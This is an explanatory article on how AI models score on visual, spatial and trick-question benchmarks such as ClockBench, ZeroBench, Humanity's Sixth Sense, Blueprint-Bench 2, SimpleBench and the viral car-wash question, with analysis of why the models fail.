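Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 clock faces. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* describes four kinds of question. The model first decides whether a clock shows a possible time and, if so, reads it, including the seconds and date if shown. Other questions ask it to add or subtract time, turn a hand by a given angle, or give the time in another time zone. Most of the test is private, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

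At launch, the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. The typical human error was three minutes, compared with an hour for the best model (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). Errors that large often come from confusing the hands or misjudging where the hour hand points. In a May 2026 test, *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, models read a hand almost perfectly when its tip reached the numerals, but badly when it stopped short, as hour hands do.

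Scores then rose steadily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gave the top score as 50.1%. Illingworth reports that by September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort read 66.7% of the clocks, compared with 90.7% for people. A small part of the rise may come from changes to the test, which Safar has rerun and expanded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scores 18.9% on a later version of the leaderboard. But the gap with people has shrunk from 76 points to 24, far more than such changes could explain. Newer models, such as Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, may have narrowed it further.

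A model running at maximum effort now leads that later leaderboard, but for a while reasoning seemed to make clock reading worse. GPT-5 Chat, which answers quickly, scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 at high effort scored 11.1%. Qwen3-VL scored 39.4% without extended reasoning and 14.4% with it, although it did slightly better on BabyVision when it reasoned. One possible explanation is that a model misreads the hands and then reasons itself away from a good first guess.

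Illingworth thinks the scores rose because clocks are easy to practise on. Software can draw any number of clock faces and label each with the right time, so a company that wants a better score can generate the training data. This is what Chollet meant by buying skill. The explanation is plausible, but no developer has confirmed it, and practice data alone would not explain why models still fail on the remaining third of the clocks.

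Image generators have a similar problem with drawing clocks. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested them on pictures of three identical clocks. When the request named no time, 67% of the pictures had all three clocks at ten past ten, the usual time in watch advertisements. When the request gave the times 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in digits, the 20 current models got all three clocks right in 34% of the pictures. Describing where each hand should point made no clear difference, at 30%, but adding a drawing of a clock dial to the description raised the score to 75%.

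### ZeroBench

ZeroBench differs from the other tests because its makers wanted it to be impossible. They wrote 100 questions about pictures in early 2025, filtering out any that the leading models of the time could answer. In one question, the solver has to work out the total cost of ordering one of everything from a restaurant menu shown at an awkward angle. Another shows a rack of gym weights. The solver has to count the dumbbells, add up the weights of those between 5 and 15 pounds, count all the kettlebells, add up their weights, and add the four results.

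No single step in the gym question is hard for a person, but the whole is tedious, and one slip spoils the answer. It is therefore a less clear case of an easy task than a pair of overlapping circles. ZeroBench also breaks its questions into 334 smaller ones, such as how many kettlebells there are. At launch the best model got 24.3% of these right. The main questions have 3.4 smaller ones on average, so if every step had to be right and the errors were independent, the chance of a fully correct answer would be

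*0.243^3.4 ≈ 0.8%*

A score near zero was to be expected even without the filtering. All 20 models tested at launch scored 0% on their first attempt. With five attempts at each question, the best model got 7% of them right at least once.

A year later, the best model answered 19% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts, according to *ZeroBench*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The best model answered only 6% correctly all five times. Most of the failures came from miscounting objects or misreading details, not from arithmetic. In July 2026, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 answered 23% correctly at least once in five attempts without tools, and Fable 5 reached 46% with Python. *ZeroBench* warns that a few of its questions probably contain errors.

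### What Python adds

Kimi's table gives four of its eight image benchmarks twice, without and with Python. That makes it possible to see where code helps.

| Test | Fable 5 alone | Fable 5 with Python | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions about images) | 81.2% | 86.5% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CharXiv (charts from research papers) | 88.9% | 93.5% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
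| MathVision (mathematics with diagrams) | 94.8% | 98.6% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
| ZeroBench (right at least once in five attempts) | 23% | 46% | 17% | 35% |
| BabyVision | not known | 90.5% | not known | 88.9% |

Python added two to five points on the benchmarks that depend heavily on knowledge or calculation, and doubled the scores on ZeroBench, where small details matter most. The same table lists PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual skills, with no mention of Python. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 59.7%, and Fable 5 scored 57.2%. There is no human score for comparison, but these results make it likely that both models would score well below 90% on BabyVision without Python.

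Python helps partly by letting a model look more closely. Enlarging a picture spreads the same detail over more patches, without adding information. With patches 16 pixels square, a picture about 410 pixels on a side makes roughly 26 by 26 of them. At four times the width and height, it makes about 103 by 103, so a small mark that shared one patch with its surroundings now fills several. This is like a person leaning in or using a magnifying glass, and it seems fair to count the result as seeing.

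A model can also use code instead of looking. To find the odd tiger, a program can cut the grid into 49 tiles, subtract them from one another and report the tile that differs most. To solve a maze, it can mark the dark pixels as walls and search for a path. A correct answer obtained this way shows that the model understood the question and knew a suitable method, but it is little evidence that the model could see which tiger was different, as a child can without code. Kimi's scores don't separate the two uses of code, so the 90.5% on BabyVision shows that Fable 5 with a computer can nearly match adults at these tasks, but not that it sees as well as they do.

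Tools also don't help a model that looks at the wrong thing. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026), a test on scientific images that would be hard for most people, gave models code and image tools. One question asked for the weight range of a faint protein spot in a laboratory image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cropped the image, measured pixels, drew guide lines and reached the same answer in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, but answered incorrectly, seemingly because it measured from the printed label beside the spot instead of from the spot. Over the whole test, Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored one point higher.

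Models from late 2026 appear to have made further progress on other published image tests. On Chartography, Surge AI's test of professional charts, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45%, GPT-6 Astra scored 71%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%. The software company Roboflow runs a test closer to the simple tasks, covering counting, identifying and locating objects, reading text, and reasoning about pictures. According to Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averages 83.4% on this test and Fable 5.1 averages 74.7%.

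Some strong models still have trouble counting. Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* (2026) lists K3 at 46.0% on counting and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.6%. K3 scored 85.7% on BabyVision with Python, but that score does not show that it can reliably count objects in photographs. The two tests use different pictures, and the models' access to tools probably differed too.

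## Space, physics and everyday scenes

The tests in the previous section mostly ask about things a picture shows. People can also infer things a picture only implies, such as whether a box would fit through a door or what someone across the room can see. On the main test of this ability, people score 93.1% and the best listed model scores 55.4%. On another spatial task, drawing a floor plan from photographs of an apartment, the best model now matches the human score, though that score comes from only 12 apartments.

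### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, HSS, with 522 questions about 288 images and 234 silent video clips. The questions require inferences that people make quickly and automatically from everyday experience, even if they would struggle to explain them. Half the clips are shorter than 76 seconds, and the longest lasts 28 minutes.

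Models answer in their own words. Each question has a reference answer and a rubric, which lists the points a correct answer must contain. Another model, Claude Opus 5, checks the answer against the rubric, and the answer counts only if it includes every point. Most rubrics have just one point, but some are demanding. In one clip, a woman takes pieces of work from others, examines them and hands them back. On one run, GPT-6 Astra identified her as an inspector but lost the mark because it didn't mention that she returned the pieces.

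The table gives an example from each of the four areas, with scores for people and for three leading models, averaged over three attempts at each question.

| Area | Example | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and causes | What will this fish hit if it keeps swimming the same way? | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% | 43.3% |
| Space | Can the diver see the black fish? | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% | 37.5% |
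| Social understanding | Who will be served next at the ice-cream stand? | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Context | Would a letter falling from the shop sign land on the stop sign? | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 48.4% |
| All | | 522 | 93.1% | 53.6% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

Astra scored highest of the 25 models in the paper, most of which scored below 40%. By 22 October, two weeks after the benchmark came out, Scale Labs listed Gemini 4 Argon slightly ahead at 55.4%. Both scores have a margin of error of about four points, so either model could be better. Later models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, may do better than both.

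Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, perhaps partly because 82 of its 110 questions use video. Nearly all the models did worse on video than on still images, by 7.3 points on average. Many models receive a clip as at most 500 frames. For the longest clip, that is one frame every 3.4 seconds, so a brief gesture can fall between two frames. When Guo and colleagues cut the limit to 10 frames, Astra's score on the videos fell from 51.7% to 33.8%.

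Astra scored only 6.6% without the images and videos, so the questions can rarely be answered from their wording alone. Guessing would probably have raised that score, but the model was instructed not to guess in this run. Most of its correct answers were lucky picks between two options, such as left and right.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents six questions that Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all got wrong in the same way on all three attempts. In one, the task is to tell from a picture of a striped flag on a pole which way the wind is blowing. The reference answer is towards the camera, but the models answered right to left across the picture. In another, the task is to tell whether the chains in a picture of horses pulling ploughs are bearing the weight of a plough. The reference answer describes the chains as taut, but the models answered that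 they hung slack.

### Other viewpoints and physical intuition

Older tests of physical intuition, such as IntPhys and Physion, mostly use simulated scenes. HSS uses photographs, films and a few paintings, and some of its question types test viewpoint and everyday physics. For the scores below, each model attempted each question once at its highest effort setting.

| What the solver has to judge | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
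|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a scene looks from another position | 50 | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| What is within reach | 27 | 22% | 59% | 52% |
| Whether things fit or work together | 41 | 56% | 56% | 34% |
| Hidden objects, weights and forces | 58 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| What is making something move or change | 33 | 61% | 45% | 39% |
| What will happen next | 51 | 53% | 43% | 39% |

Astra leads overall but is by far the worst of the three at judging reach. One question was how many of the white-haired people in a photograph could touch a nearby light pole without moving. Astra answered that one man could, but the reference answer is that they all stand too far away. Astra scored 22% on these questions at four of its five effort settings and 26% at the other. There were too few questions for the exact scores to mean much, but it is surprising that extra reasoning made little or no difference.

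The viewpoint questions resemble mental-rotation tests, which require picturing an object or scene from another angle. One asks whom a child in a gold jacket would be facing after turning 90 degrees to the right. But models seldom seem to fail at the rotation itself. Guo and colleagues attributed 9% of the failures on viewpoint questions to converting the scene to the wrong viewpoint, 28% to misreading which way someone or something faced, and 23% to misjudging a line of sight. In the diver question, for example, the diver is swimming to the right and the black fish is behind, but Astra answered that the diver had a clear view of the fish.

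Misreading direction also accounts for 42% of the failures to predict what happens next. The fish in the table's first example is pointing downwards, so it would hit the sand. Astra misread it as heading for a coral-covered rock to the lower left. Astra's prediction follows from that misreading, so the failure is weak evidence that the model misunderstands how things move.

On questions about what makes something move, the most common failure was missing the decisive clue. One question was what would have to happen for a small wheeled robot, pictured upside down with its wheels in the air, to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it would need power and a program to turn its wheels, which is true of robots in general, but it overlooked that this one would first have to be turned over.

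Across the benchmark, 53% of failures came from misreading what the picture showed, 41% from missing or misreading what it implied, and only 5% from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right facts. These shares are rough, because Claude Opus 5 assigned the causes by comparing each wrong answer with the reference answer. Even so, the large share of misread pictures fits poorly with the benchmark's aim of going beyond perception. The reviewers rejected questions that a close-up would settle, but enlarging part of a picture does little to reveal depth or direction, which people simply see.

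### More reasoning and closer looks

Guo and colleagues tested three models at several effort settings and concluded that deliberate reasoning was not the main driver of performance. Their figures give it a larger part than that suggests. Weighted by the number of questions of each type, the scores work out roughly as follows:

| Model | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39% | 50% |
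| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 40% |

The three models scored almost the same at their lowest settings, so most of Astra's lead in this comparison came from what it gained by reasoning for longer. (Its 50% comes from a single attempt at each question, which is why it differs from its main score of 53.6%.) More effort did not help on every type of question. Astra's score for working out past events fell from 64% to 50% when it moved up one setting, but that is a difference of seven questions out of 50, and chance could explain much of it.

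Tools helped some models more than others. On 388 of the questions, the researchers ran four models in harnesses that let them crop and enlarge pictures or extract more frames from a video. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 28.4% to 35.8% and GPT-6 Astra from 54.4% to 59.3%. The Claude models wrote 12 to 14 times as many reasoning tokens as they had without the harness, while the OpenAI models wrote at most about twice as many, so the difference in gains may reflect how extensively each system searched.

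One clip shows the end of a rugby match, and the question is which team probably won. Opus 5 at first chose the team in red and black because it interpreted a kneeling player in white as defeated. With tools, it went through the seconds after the final whistle frame by frame, enlarged a group of players and found the team in white celebrating.

Closer inspection did not help with depth. Across the four models, failures caused by mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space went from 102 to 101, while most other common errors fell by a fifth to a third. One of these pictures shows a light bulb hanging above a bald man, and the question is where the bulb would land if it fell. Without tools, Opus 5 answered correctly three times that it would fall behind him. With tools, it measured the bulb's position in the picture, drew a vertical line down from it and concluded that the bulb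 would land on his head, even though it had considered that the bulb might hang further back.

### Selection, answer keys and grading

Annotators wrote 3,466 questions for HSS, and only 522 survived three rounds of review. Reviewers dropped questions if the answer was plainly visible or if they could not all agree on it. Selecting for agreement makes sense in a test of what people find obvious, but it also raises the human score. The 93.1% human score therefore measures how well people do on questions that other people already found clear, and is a weaker measure of how well they read scenes in general.

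Guo and colleagues describe no filtering against models, so a question could be included whether or not any particular model failed it. Most of the 24 models score below 40%, so even without hidden filtering, most questions would be likely to have several failures. Of the 522 questions, 503 were each failed by at least five models.

Some of the reference answers are open to dispute:

- A photograph shows a row of law books, and the question is whether two more volumes would fit between a light blue book and a separator. All three leading models answered that there was too little room. According to Elorian's page, the books would fit "in the gaps already there". The paper's fuller answer has someone first push the other books along and stand them more upright, which the question never mentions.
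- Another question asks what caused a pile of debris. Astra blamed an earthquake, but the reference answer is that nobody can tell from the picture. Astra was overconfident, though the wording does invite a guess.
- A question about an aircraft engine from the 1920s asks whether the cage around a shaft spins with it. The correct answer is that it doesn't, because the cage is bolted to the casing. It is doubtful that any attentive adult would know this, as the benchmark's own rules require.
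- In a landscape painting, a traveller with two dogs has come into view from the bottom edge, according to the reference answer. The models' answer, the lower-left side, is at least close.

Bad answer keys can't explain most of the gap. The 20 people who took the test matched the key on all but about 36 questions, and the best model matched it on nearly 200 fewer than they did. Bad keys could account for that only if the test-takers had made the same mistakes as the question writers on a very large number of questions. They may have shared some mistakes, since both groups were annotators, but answers such as the one about the upside-down robot are wrong however the question is read.

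The grading looks consistent. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each graded five models' answers, and all three agreed on 95.2% of them. OpenAI's judge was about two points stricter than the other two, but all three ranked the models in the same order. There was no clear sign that any judge favoured its own company's models. However, the judges worked from the reference answers without seeing the pictures, so their agreement is not evidence that the reference answers are right.

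The benchmark's makers have a commercial interest in the result. They come mainly from Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Elorian, a start-up that builds visual AI. Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026) reports that Elorian had raised $55 million at a $300 million valuation. Elorian's co-founder Andrew Dai compared the big labs' models' ability to make sense of pictures to that of a three-year-old. Eight days after the benchmark came out, Elorian launched its first model, Glimpse. gen-ai.news' *Elorian’s first AI model wants to reason with images* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, Glimpse beat Astra at reasoning about scientific charts and captioning short videos. Neither task tests the everyday inferences that HSS covers.

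This interest is a reason to check the questions, which anyone can do because the dataset is public, and to be cautious about Elorian's broader story. According to Fast Company Middle East, Dai believes that frontier language models have hit a ceiling because they can't reason effectively about the physical world. His own company's benchmark gives little support to the idea of a ceiling. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5% on it, Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 took only a few months.

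### Floor plans from apartment photographs

Progress has been just as quick on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026. An AI agent receives about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and must draw its floor plan. The agent works through 50 apartments in turn and can keep notes from one to the next, for instance on how apartments are usually laid out.

The score depends mainly on which rooms connect to which. Half of it is the Jaccard similarity, the number of connections that appear in both the true plan and the agent's plan, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a hall opens onto a kitchen, a bedroom, a bathroom and a living room, and the agent gets everything right except that it connects the kitchen to the living room instead of the hall. The two plans share three connections and contain five different ones between them, so the similarity is

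*3 ÷ 5 = 0.6*

The rest of the score covers the number of doors in each room, the overall density of connections, the total numbers of rooms and doors, and orientation. The comparison allows for plans that are rotated or mirrored. Andon Labs rescales the result so a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
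| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.245 |

The last three models were the leaders when the benchmark came out. All models get the number of rooms about 90% right, so they differ mostly in how well they work out how the rooms connect.

The exact tie between Gemini 4 Carbon and people is a coincidence of rounding and sampling. Andon Labs tested people on only 12 of the apartments, which may have been easier or harder than the full set. Even if they were typical, an average over 12 is imprecise. If a person's scores usually vary by about 0.2 from one apartment to another, the standard error of the average is

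*0.2 ÷ √12 ≈ 0.06*

so the human score on all 50 apartments could easily be 0.5 or 0.65. Carbon has probably reached the human range, but a larger human test could put it somewhat ahead or behind.

People don't find this task effortless either. Most can find their way around an apartment after a short visit, but reconstructing its layout from a stack of photographs is slow work, and the people tested fell well short of a perfect score. The tie is good evidence that models can combine many views of a place into one layout, but it is less relevant to Moravec's paradox than a tie on HSS would be.

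### Gaps that closed and gaps that stayed open

The remaining gaps do not seem to be limited to tests whose makers picked questions that models fail. HSS was not filtered this way, and the best models still fail almost half of it. Top models now do much better on *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark that did use such a filter. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected elementary questions in text and pictures, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and then built a family of four similar questions around it. By November the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly, without tools.

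Even the top five models averaged 85.8% on the elementary questions when they had to answer every version of a question correctly on repeated attempts. Across all 18 models tested, errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

A better explanation is whether the picture shows the answer. The mugs and their steam are in the picture, and so are the answers to most questions in BabyVision, where the best model now nearly matches adults when it can use code. Results on HSS follow the same pattern. When Guo and colleagues let models use tools to inspect the pictures, scores rose by 31 points on finding patterns and by 20 on working out past events, which often leave visible traces, but by only five on judging what is within reach. A single photograph flattens the scene, and cropping and enlarging it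 adds no information about depth.

Floor plans seem to contradict this, because drawing one depends on how rooms fit together in three dimensions. But the agent has about 20 photographs from different positions, and can work out which rooms a doorway joins when it appears in two of them. The scoring also gives far more weight to connections between rooms than to distances, so an agent can do well without judging how far away anything is. This explanation would be easy to test by giving models several views of the scenes in HSS and checking whether the depth errors disappear.

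How answers are checked may also affect how much models improve on a task. A program can compare a model's floor plan with the real one, so the task suits the kind of training that improved models on grid puzzles. When the question is who is paying least attention in a meeting, a person has to write the answer key and a judge has to apply it. This fits the claim by Chollet and colleagues that models improve most reliably where a program can verify their answers, though no developer has said that it trains on floor plans.

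The tests also differ in age. A model matched the human score on Blueprint-Bench 2 about five months after the test came out, and the gap on BabyVision nearly closed in about six months. The HSS scores date from the benchmark's first two weeks, before developers had much chance to work on it.

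## Trick questions in plain text

Models often fail questions about pictures because they misread the picture. Plain text removes that difficulty, but for several years leading models also failed short written questions that most people get right. By mid-2026, the best models had roughly caught up with people on SimpleBench, a well-known collection of such questions. Strong models can still get a new question wrong, as happened with one about a car wash in February 2026.

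### SimpleBench

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the SimpleBench test has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. Each question has six options, so guessing would earn about 17%. A model answers every question five times, and its score is the average. Most of the questions are private, but Weights & Biases hosts a copy of the ten public ones. SimpleBench's own *Simple Bench Public* dates the benchmark's report to October 2024 and lists its authors only as Philip and Hemang.

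In one of these, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes per minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. How many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The options are 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5.

The tempting path is to calculate. Five cubes a minute for four minutes makes 20, so the number added in the third minute is

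*20 − 4 − 5 − 0 = 11*

The answer is 0, because a pan hot enough to crisp an egg melts ice. The options also include 20 and 11, which makes arithmetic seem like the right approach.

Other public questions work in a similar way. In one, Agatha tapes her walking stick to the top of a stack of five ham sandwiches and walks off. Only a slice of bread goes with her, so four whole sandwiches stay behind. Another question changes a famous logic puzzle about two sisters, one truthful and one not, so that both always lie. The solver can ask either sister which path leads to the treasure and avoid the path she names.

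The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, and the next two come from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| o3, high effort | 2025 | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 79.6% |
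| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| People | | 83.7% |

Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists leaderboard scores from 8 September of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, both above the human figure. Tabbit, which makes a web browser, marks these scores as unverified. The introduction on SimpleBench's own site still gives Claude Fable's 81.9% as the top score, and Epoch AI's page lists no scores, so neither confirms that a model has passed people. Even if Tabbit's record is accurate, Fable 5.1's lead over the human figure is about six questions, and that figure comes from only nine people.

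Reasoning models gained less here than on the grid puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.9% without extended reasoning and 46.4% with it, and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 18.1%, barely better than guessing. The difference was larger for DeepSeek, where V3 scored 18.9% and R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 30.9%. The benchmark's standard prompt narrows the gap by telling ordinary models to think step by step too. More reasoning also doesn't help a model that is solving the wrong problem, since a model that treats the ice-cube question as one about averages can check its arithmetic many times and still answer 20.

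### Familiar problems with a detail changed

A model may answer a new question wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it follows a habit. In several experiments, researchers tried to tell these causes apart by changing one detail of a problem that models should handle.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. They gave GPT-4 four versions of the question that differed only in the numbers, 60 times each. It was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother.

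The same models usually answered correctly when asked how many girls the family had, which is the same number, so neither the arithmetic nor the family terms explain the failure. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't help, because on the hard versions the most common answer was wrong. Nezhurina and colleagues also found large swings in accuracy in two early reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

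*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied the same idea to school mathematics. It turned word problems into templates, filled them with new names and numbers, and in one version added an irrelevant remark. Models did somewhat worse when the numbers changed and much worse when the remark was added. There seem to be no published scores for 2026 reasoning models on this test or the sibling question, so the old results don't show how robust current models are.

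For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 well-known riddles and edited each one to remove the catch. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days later.

| | Original riddles | Catch removed |
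|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Inventing a trick caused 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle, and some models continued as many as 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

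Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less affected. It got 91% right across both kinds of riddle and had the smallest drop between them. But none of the nine models used extended reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how reasoning models would do.

Two studies found similar failures on logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 famous puzzles. Models were nearly perfect on the originals but did clearly worse than people on the altered versions. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) had people edit famous puzzles until the solution was trivial. These editors were instructed to check that large models still gave the old answer, and to start again if the models didn't, so the paper's failure rates don't show how often models fail on altered puzzles in general.

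### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024 people noticed that leading chatbots often said "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. This failure is simpler to explain than the others because the model doesn't receive the word as individual letters.

A model might receive the word "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number. The number for "berry" doesn't show that it has two r's, so the model can know this only if it has learned the spelling from its training text. To say immediately how many r's are in "strawberry", it must also recall the spelling of all three tokens and add up the r's without writing anything down.

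Counting the r's in "strawberry" is easier for a model if it spells the word out first. When it writes s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y with a space or comma between the letters, each letter usually becomes its own token. Those tokens become part of the model's input, so it can go through them in order and keep a running count, which reaches one at the third letter, two at the eighth, and three at the ninth. Reasoning models can do this before they answer, and a model that can run code can use a program to count. The spelling method still fails if the model misspells the word, which is more likely with rare or invented words.

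A developer could also fix the famous "strawberry" question by training the model to answer "three". Asking it to count letters in a less famous word is an easy way to check whether it has really improved at counting.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? You should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

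One such failure shows that a model can make the mistake, but not how often it does. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked each model once and then ten more times. On the single run, 11 models said to drive. Over ten runs, five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes and 33 never were. The overall share of correct answers hardly changed, at 21% on the single run and 20% over the ten. What changed was the picture of individual models. GPT-5 had passed the single run but was right in only seven of the ten repeats. A model with a true success rate of 70% passes a single test 70% of the time, but the chance that it passes ten in a row is

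*0.7^10 ≈ 3%*

Ten runs is still a small sample. A model that is right 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right, and one that is right 26% of the time has about the same chance of getting all ten wrong.

Perplexity's Sonar said to drive on the first run, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than the short drive. It made the same argument in all ten repeats, but concluded each time that the user should walk. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose driving, so the question is harder than it looks.

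Small changes to the prompt can also reverse the result. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a 100-metre version, with 20 trials for each prompt. The model never got the bare question right, but it scored 30% when the prompt added facts about the car, such as where it was parked, and 85% when the prompt made it state the task before answering. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that this last kind of prompt worked every time on Sonnet 4.6 when used alone, but 30% of the time or less inside a long prompt written for a commercial product. A screenshot of one answer is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to other prompts.

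### How fast models learn a viral question

Once a trick question is famous, a model with web search can find discussions of it online. In one of Opper's later polls, Sonar Pro, which searches the web, answered that you should take the car and cited write-ups of the "AI car wash test". Developers can also train models on the question, and even if they don't, discussions of it will be in later models' training data.

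Even so, many models had not learned it months later. Opper, the company that published Wunderlich's test, has since let users put questions to many models at once. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 votes were for walking. In another Opper poll, walking won by 22 votes to 12. These polls include small and old models, so they reflect the range of models in use more than the best ones.

A model can also learn the right answer to a trick question without learning the reason for it. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. Moving a couch, for example, becomes moving a lamp, which a person can carry. A model that has learned when the requirement applies should change its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but after the edit it still chose the more cautious option, which was no longer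 necessary, in 18% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a requirement that did apply, so a test with only the original questions would have overstated every model's ability.

The models still had trouble with close variants of the car-wash question. When the user wanted new tyres from a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues collected these answers around July 2026, five months after the original question went viral.

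### Surface patterns or a charitable reading

One explanation for these failures is that models respond to a question's wording and style rather than its meaning. "Fifty metres" usually appears with walking, and a question that sounds like a riddle usually involves a trick. Another explanation is that models treat the question as a mistaken version of a likelier one, and answer that instead. A person who hears the cowboy riddle with the wrong day may well assume the speaker has misremembered it and answer the familiar version.

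The charitable explanation has some direct support. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) alters a classic puzzle about breeding rabbits so that the first pair is permanently infertile and the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning gave the correct answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning, dismissed it as trivial, decided that the infertility must be temporary and solved the standard puzzle. Some altered riddles also encourage this kind of reinterpretation because they keep the question of how an event is possible, which suggests that the event needs explaining even though it is now ordinary.

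This explanation works less well elsewhere. GPT-4's success rate collapsed when Alice had four sisters instead of one, though nothing about that change suggests a mistake. The explanation also doesn't cover why models stay cautious after a hidden requirement is removed, because they have no better-known question to fall back on. Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from ten metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. The preference for walking faded with distance along almost the same curve as when the user only wanted coffee. Needing to bring the car made the models somewhat more likely to choose driving at every distance, but six of them still preferred walking until the car wash was between 200 metres and three kilometres away.

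That curve isn't decisive, because a model that assumed the car was already at the car wash would produce a similar one. Claude Opus 4.5 advised one user to walk there and then drive the car through the wash, which makes sense only if the car is already there. But a helpful adviser who makes such an assumption should state it, and the wrong answers in Wunderlich's test usually just recommended walking as efficient and good for the environment.

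Which explanation is right matters for the remedy, although Fascendini and colleagues argue that it makes little difference because the model fails to check what the question requires in either case. If models are guessing at the user's intention, telling them that the wording is deliberate should fix most of the errors. If they are following surface patterns, telling them this may only lead them to follow a different pattern.

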